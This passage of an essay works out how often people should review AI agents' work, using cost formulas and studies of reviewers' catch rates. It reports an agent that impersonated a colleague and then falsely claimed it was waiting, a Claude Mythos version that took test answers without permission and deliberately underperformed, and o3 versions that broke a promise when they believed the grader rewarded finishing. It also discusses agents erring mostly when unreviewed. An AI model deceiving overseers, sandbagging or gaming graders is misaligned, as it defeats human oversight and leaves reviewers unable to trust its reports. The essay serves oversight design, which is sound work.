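Reviewing costs c/n per step. An error can come anywhere in the interval, so on average the agent takes about n/2 more steps before anyone looks, and the repair costs about h·n/2. Together:

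cost per step ≈ c/n + p·h·n/2

A longer interval saves money on reviews and adds to the cost of repairs. The total is lowest when the two amounts are equal, which gives

n = √(2c / (p·h))

In an invented example, an agent rewrites product pages for an online shop. A review costs $20, one step in a thousand goes wrong, and each step taken after the mistake adds $4 to the repair. The cheapest interval between reviews is then n = √(40 ÷ 0.004) = 100 steps. If the reviewer replies more slowly and the agent's idle time quadruples the cost of a review to $80, the interval doubles to n = √(160 ÷ 0.004) = 200 steps.

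| Steps between reviews | Cost per step if a review costs $20 | Cost per step if a review costs $80 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20.00 | $80.00 |
| 50 | $0.50 | $1.70 |
| 100 | $0.40 | $1.00 |
| 200 | $0.50 | $0.80 |
| 400 | $0.85 | $1.00 |

Approving every step costs 50 times as much as reviewing at the best interval when each review costs $20, and 100 times as much when each costs $80. An interval close to the best one costs little more. For example, an owner who overestimates the error rate fourfold will review twice as often as she should, but pay only 25 per cent more.

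A slow reply raises c only if the agent waits for it. If the agent carries on, each error continues for the extra steps the agent takes before the reply arrives. These steps correspond to a rover's blind distance. With d extra steps, the cost per step rises by p·h·d, whatever the interval. For the agent that takes 120 actions in ten minutes, the increase is $0.48, which raises the total at the best interval from $0.40 to $0.88. Waiting is slightly cheaper at $0.80, and would be much cheaper than carrying on if the agent were faster or the error costlier.

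Computer operators faced a similar choice long before AI agents. A long calculation can crash partway, so they save its state at "checkpoints" and restart from the latest one. In 1974, Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, worked out how often to save:

interval = √(2 × time to save × average time between failures)

This formula has the same form. The time to save is c, the time between failures is 1/p, and h is 1 because a lost minute of work takes a minute to repeat. Young's example was an IBM computer that failed every 14.7 hours on average and needed 15 seconds to save, which gives an interval of 21 minutes between saves. Engineers now call this the Young/Daly formula, and the survey *Checkpointing à la Young/Daly* discusses its use on supercomputers.

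Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, derived a version of the formula for AI agents. When a check fails, their agent repeats everything since the last check, however late the error came. That doubles the average amount of work repeated, so the 2 disappears and the best interval is roughly √(c/p), where c is the size of a check, measured in model calls, and p is the chance that a step goes wrong. They tested it on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using chains of sixteen calculations with very large numbers, in which about 5 per cent of steps went wrong. When a check was equivalent to 1, 4 or 16 calls, the interval that used the fewest calls overall was 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively.

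Those results match the rule that quadrupling the cost doubles the interval, but more closely than their exact formula predicts. The formula puts the best intervals at about 4, 7 and 12, and they compared only a limited set of intervals. The check was also a program that never made a mistake, unlike any human reviewer.

### What the formula leaves out

Errors may not come at a steady rate. Zhao and colleagues found that the error rate varied sharply from one point to another even in those chains of calculations. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues warn that an agent's goals may shift gradually when it works for a long time without oversight. If that happens, p would rise during the job.

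Other evidence points to the beginning of a run. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the fault that caused each failure. The typical fault occurred when the run was 18 per cent complete and became visible only after another two thirds of the run. Their method was bound to favour early faults because they looked for the earliest one that mattered. Still, the long gap is a good reason to review an agent's plan before the agent has done much work based on it, instead of spacing all reviews evenly.

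The formula also treats every review as perfect. If a review catches an error with probability q, the error survives (1 − q)/q further reviews on average, and the best interval becomes

n = √(c / (p·h·(1/q − 1/2)))

| Chance that a review catches an error | Best interval | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 steps | $0.40 |
| 50% | 58 steps | $0.69 |
| 10% | 23 steps | $1.74 |

A careless reviewer should therefore look more often, but frequent requests made Anthropic's testers careless. The table is also optimistic because it is based on the reviewer having a fresh chance to catch an error at each review, whereas someone who has overlooked an error once will probably overlook it again.

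Reviews also vary in length, since a record of 200 steps takes longer to read than one of 100. If each step takes the same time to read, reading adds the same time per step at every interval, so it doesn't change which interval is best. That depends on the fixed part of c, which includes the interruption, the wait and catching up on the task. A very long record may also lower the catch rate, which favours shorter intervals.

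Finally, the cost of repairing an error may jump instead of growing evenly. A wrong price on a draft page costs the owner nothing until the agent publishes the page and customers start ordering. When a single step causes most of the damage, the owner needs a check before that step, wherever it falls in the interval between checks.

### Actions that nobody can undo

A review after an irreversible action comes too late, so the spacing of reviews is beside the point. The choice is whether to ask a person before the action. Asking prevents a loss only if the action is wrong and the reviewer notices, so it pays when

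(chance of error) × (chance the reviewer catches it) × (loss) > cost of asking

Suppose an agent is about to permanently delete an archive. There is a 0.001 chance that it has picked the wrong one, and that mistake would cost the company $100,000. If a reviewer catches half of such errors, asking her first is worth 0.001 × 0.5 × $100,000 = $50. If she catches a tenth, it is worth $10. If each request costs $20, asking is worthwhile only with the more attentive reviewer. If each costs $80, she would have to catch more than 80 per cent of errors to justify it.

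Both catch rates are realistic. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people handed programming tasks to an agent, which sometimes returned code with a defect that the automatic checks missed. The participants caught 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 per cent. They caught 12 of 24 when the agent's previous task had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task had come in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the true rate may be well above a tenth, but the extra caution after a visible failure seems to have faded quickly.

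The participants usually could not tell when they had missed something. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They had spent an average of 5.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 10.8 when they found the defect. An organisation therefore has to measure the catch rate instead of asking its reviewers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests using real past cases as well as planting known errors. People with plenty of time work out the right answer to each case, and the organisation compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload.

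The chance of error is harder to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that an agent makes fewer than one error in a thousand, an owner needs about 3,000 error-free trials, and few companies delete archives that often. The rule also treats a small chance of a large loss as equivalent to a certain loss of the average amount. If losing $100,000 would bankrupt a company, its agent should ask even when asking isn't worthwhile under the rule.

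Even when asking a reviewer isn't worthwhile, the risk of a wrong deletion remains. In the example, each deletion carries an expected loss of $100, and the inattentive reviewer removes only $10 of it. A waiting period that let the company recover 95 per cent of wrongly deleted archives would remove $95, nearly twice as much as the attentive reviewer does.

### Stopping, waiting and slowing down

The remedies carry over to AI agents less well than the arithmetic does. A rover on level ground can usually stop safely, but even returning an agent to an earlier state may not be enough.

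Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again. They used an AI model to make these classifications, mostly for question-answering tasks, so the proportions may not hold for office work. Effects outside the agent are a more general problem. A restored agent that doesn't know it has sent a payment may send another. Ordinary software can avoid this by attaching the same identifying code to each attempt, but an agent writes its request afresh, so the bank's system may not recognise it as a repeat.

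An agent's surroundings may change while it waits for an answer, whereas the rocks around Lunokhod 2 stayed where they were. An agent may ask whether to buy a flight for $300 and get a "yes" two hours later, when the price is $450. The overseer can instead approve any action that meets set conditions, such as booking a direct flight under $320 before noon on Tuesday. Her answer then stays correct if prices or flights change within those limits.

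Waiting can also conceal a failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. An overseer who glanced at its status would have seen nothing wrong.

Slowing down works only partly for AI agents. A rover's hazards are mostly in front of its wheels, so moving slowly gives the driver time to see them. Slowing an agent limits damage that accumulates, but a single destructive command, like the one at PocketOS, can be disastrous at any speed.

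### What the overseer sees

The Lunokhod driver's pictures were coarse and late, but they came from a camera that recorded the ground whether or not the driver had judged it correctly. The overseer of an AI agent, however, often reads the agent's own account of its work, which can contain the same mistake as the work itself.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of this at Microsoft. One participant read in an agent's log that it had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, although the cart held only two. The researchers then designed a clearer display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with twelve people, the display helped them find errors faster but did not make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more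 confident that the agent was right.

People found full records long and repetitive, so these are not an easy alternative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only the results does not reliably catch agents' errors and that people need to assess the work as it happens. An overseer who takes hours to respond can't assess work in progress.

Lunokhod's free-rolling ninth wheel, which measured distance independently of the driven wheels, suggests a better approach. For an agent, the equivalent is a simple program that counts the items in the cart or the records in the database and sends the result directly to the overseer. The program checks only what somebody thought to measure, but the agent's misunderstanding can't affect the count.

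### How many people, and at what price

Many people watched a single Lunokhod, whereas AI agents outnumber the people who watch them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that Anthropic has published about its own operations. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August 2026. Automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of their work a week. After further filtering, people read about 50 of these, summarised by AI, which is at most one in a million of all the agents' records.

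The engineers who give the agents their tasks also see some of the work, so human attention is greater than that fraction implies, but still far less than that of a crew watching every picture. Running many agents also changes the risk. Copies of one model tend to share its weaknesses, so a mistake that a single rover would make once may occur in thousands of places. The similarity also helps, because someone who finds the mistake in one agent's work knows what to look for in the others'.

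More staff can shorten an agent's delay, but nobody can shorten the signal delay to the Moon. In the simple queue model, an overseer whose requests fill 90 per cent of her day takes ten minutes to answer on average. If a second person takes half of the requests, the average falls to 1.8 minutes. Suppose the faster answers bring the cost of a review in the online shop from $80 back to $20. With the best interval between reviews at each cost, that saves $0.40 per step, or $400 a day if the agents take 1,000 steps. The second person is worth hiring if she costs less than that.

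The comparison fails most clearly here, because a company that describes its overseers as unavoidably slow has usually decided not to pay for faster ones. Companies can also be tempted to remove overseers entirely, and Pistillo and colleagues expect competition to push them to do so. They quote Anthropic's estimate that its Claude sessions spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input, so agents that never waited could finish up to five times as fast.

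Faster replies don't guarantee better ones. Lunokhod 2's controllers had eight minutes while the rover was in the crater and still moved it with the lid open.

In 1973 the human drivers were clearly better judges than the rover, because no computer on it could recognise a rock. Today an agent may well understand a piece of code better than the person reviewing it. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners caught 17 per cent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though those groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference.

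The overseer still knows some things better than the agent, above all what she wants, though that can change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people revise what they counted as a correct result as the agent worked, so an agent that followed the original request perfectly could still disappoint them.

### Aims that nobody chose

A rover has no aims. The fault that made Lunokhod 1's automation unit burn out the brake magnets was no more likely to occur when the crew wasn't watching. Training, however, can give an AI model something closer to an aim, which its users or developers may not have chosen.

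Much of the training of AI agents uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The model may learn to do what people want, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call the second behavior reward-seeking. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what people want.

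In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (July 2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in one training run and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

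| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what seemed likely to earn a reward. A test that gave the models a reason to falsify reports had a similar result. To check whether the late version was simply more suggestible, the researchers also gave the models conflicting preferences from other authorities on harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. The late version's sensitivity to the grader had grown during training, but its response to conflicts between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law had changed much less.

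The evidence comes from a single training run, without the safety training that a released model receives, and mostly from short programming tasks. In December, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reported that an attempt to repeat the experiment on a different model, Olmo 3, found no such effect. Olmo may not seek reward, or the invented documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a negative result on a new model would be hard to interpret. So training can produce this aim, but nobody knows how common it is in the agents people use.

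Researchers are starting to study when reward-seeking appears. In the simplified mathematical model from *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes it more likely. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

Such an aim makes p in the check-interval formula depend on whether the agent expects a check. An owner would normally estimate p from tests, where the agent has good reason to think it is being scored. If the true rate without a check were nearly ten times higher, the ratio of 87 per cent to 9, her interval would be about three times too long. The agent's errors would also no longer be scattered at random but concentrated in the steps that nobody reviews.

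Reward-seeking also lowers the catch rate, because a reward-seeking agent tries to produce work that its reviewer will approve, which makes its errors harder to spot than accidental ones. Højmark and colleagues cite a case Anthropic documented, in which a version of Claude Mythos obtained the correct answers to a test without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A reviewer who catches half of the errors her employer plants to test her might catch almost none of this kind. Under the rule for irreversible actions, asking is more valuable when errors are more likely and less valuable when the reviewer catches fewer of them. As the catch rate approaches zero, so does the value of asking, however large the loss.

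Reviews at unpredictable times would give the agent less opportunity to behave well only when a review is due. They cost more, because an error continues on average for a full review interval, rather than half of one, before the next review. In the $20 example, the best average interval falls from 100 steps to 71, and the cost per step rises from $0.40 to $0.57. Unpredictable reviews work only if the agent can't tell when one is coming and the reviewer can recognise the problem.

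### When the agent errs less than its reviewer

Capable, well-tested agents may still make fewer mistakes than hurried reviewers. Suppose an agent gets one step in a thousand wrong, and a reviewer wrongly changes one sound step in a hundred. Over 1,000 steps, the agent makes about one error, which the reviewer may catch, and she introduces about ten of her own. Her review makes the work worse unless the agent's error would have been far more harmful than hers.

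Automatic checks can improve on both. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 70 chains of sixteen linked mathematics problems. It solved 64 chains without error when it worked through each in one go, and all 70 when it took the problems one at a time and an automatic check accepted or rejected each answer. Splitting up the work may explain some of the gain, though the model solved only 65 chains when it worked step by step without a check. Anthropic's classifier likewise stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did.

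This argument is convincing for work whose results someone can check independently, such as mathematics or code with thorough tests. In such work, a long record with few errors is good evidence that the next step will be right. The argument is less convincing when the right answer depends on what the user meant, or when the danger is that the agent has an aim that tests don't reveal. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in public use from one that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. A model that seeks reward is likely to do well on tests because they are graded.

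A hurried reviewer also offers little protection against such a model, because it will try to satisfy her as it would any other grader. But an agent without permission to delete the archive can't delete it, whatever its aims and however tired its reviewer is.
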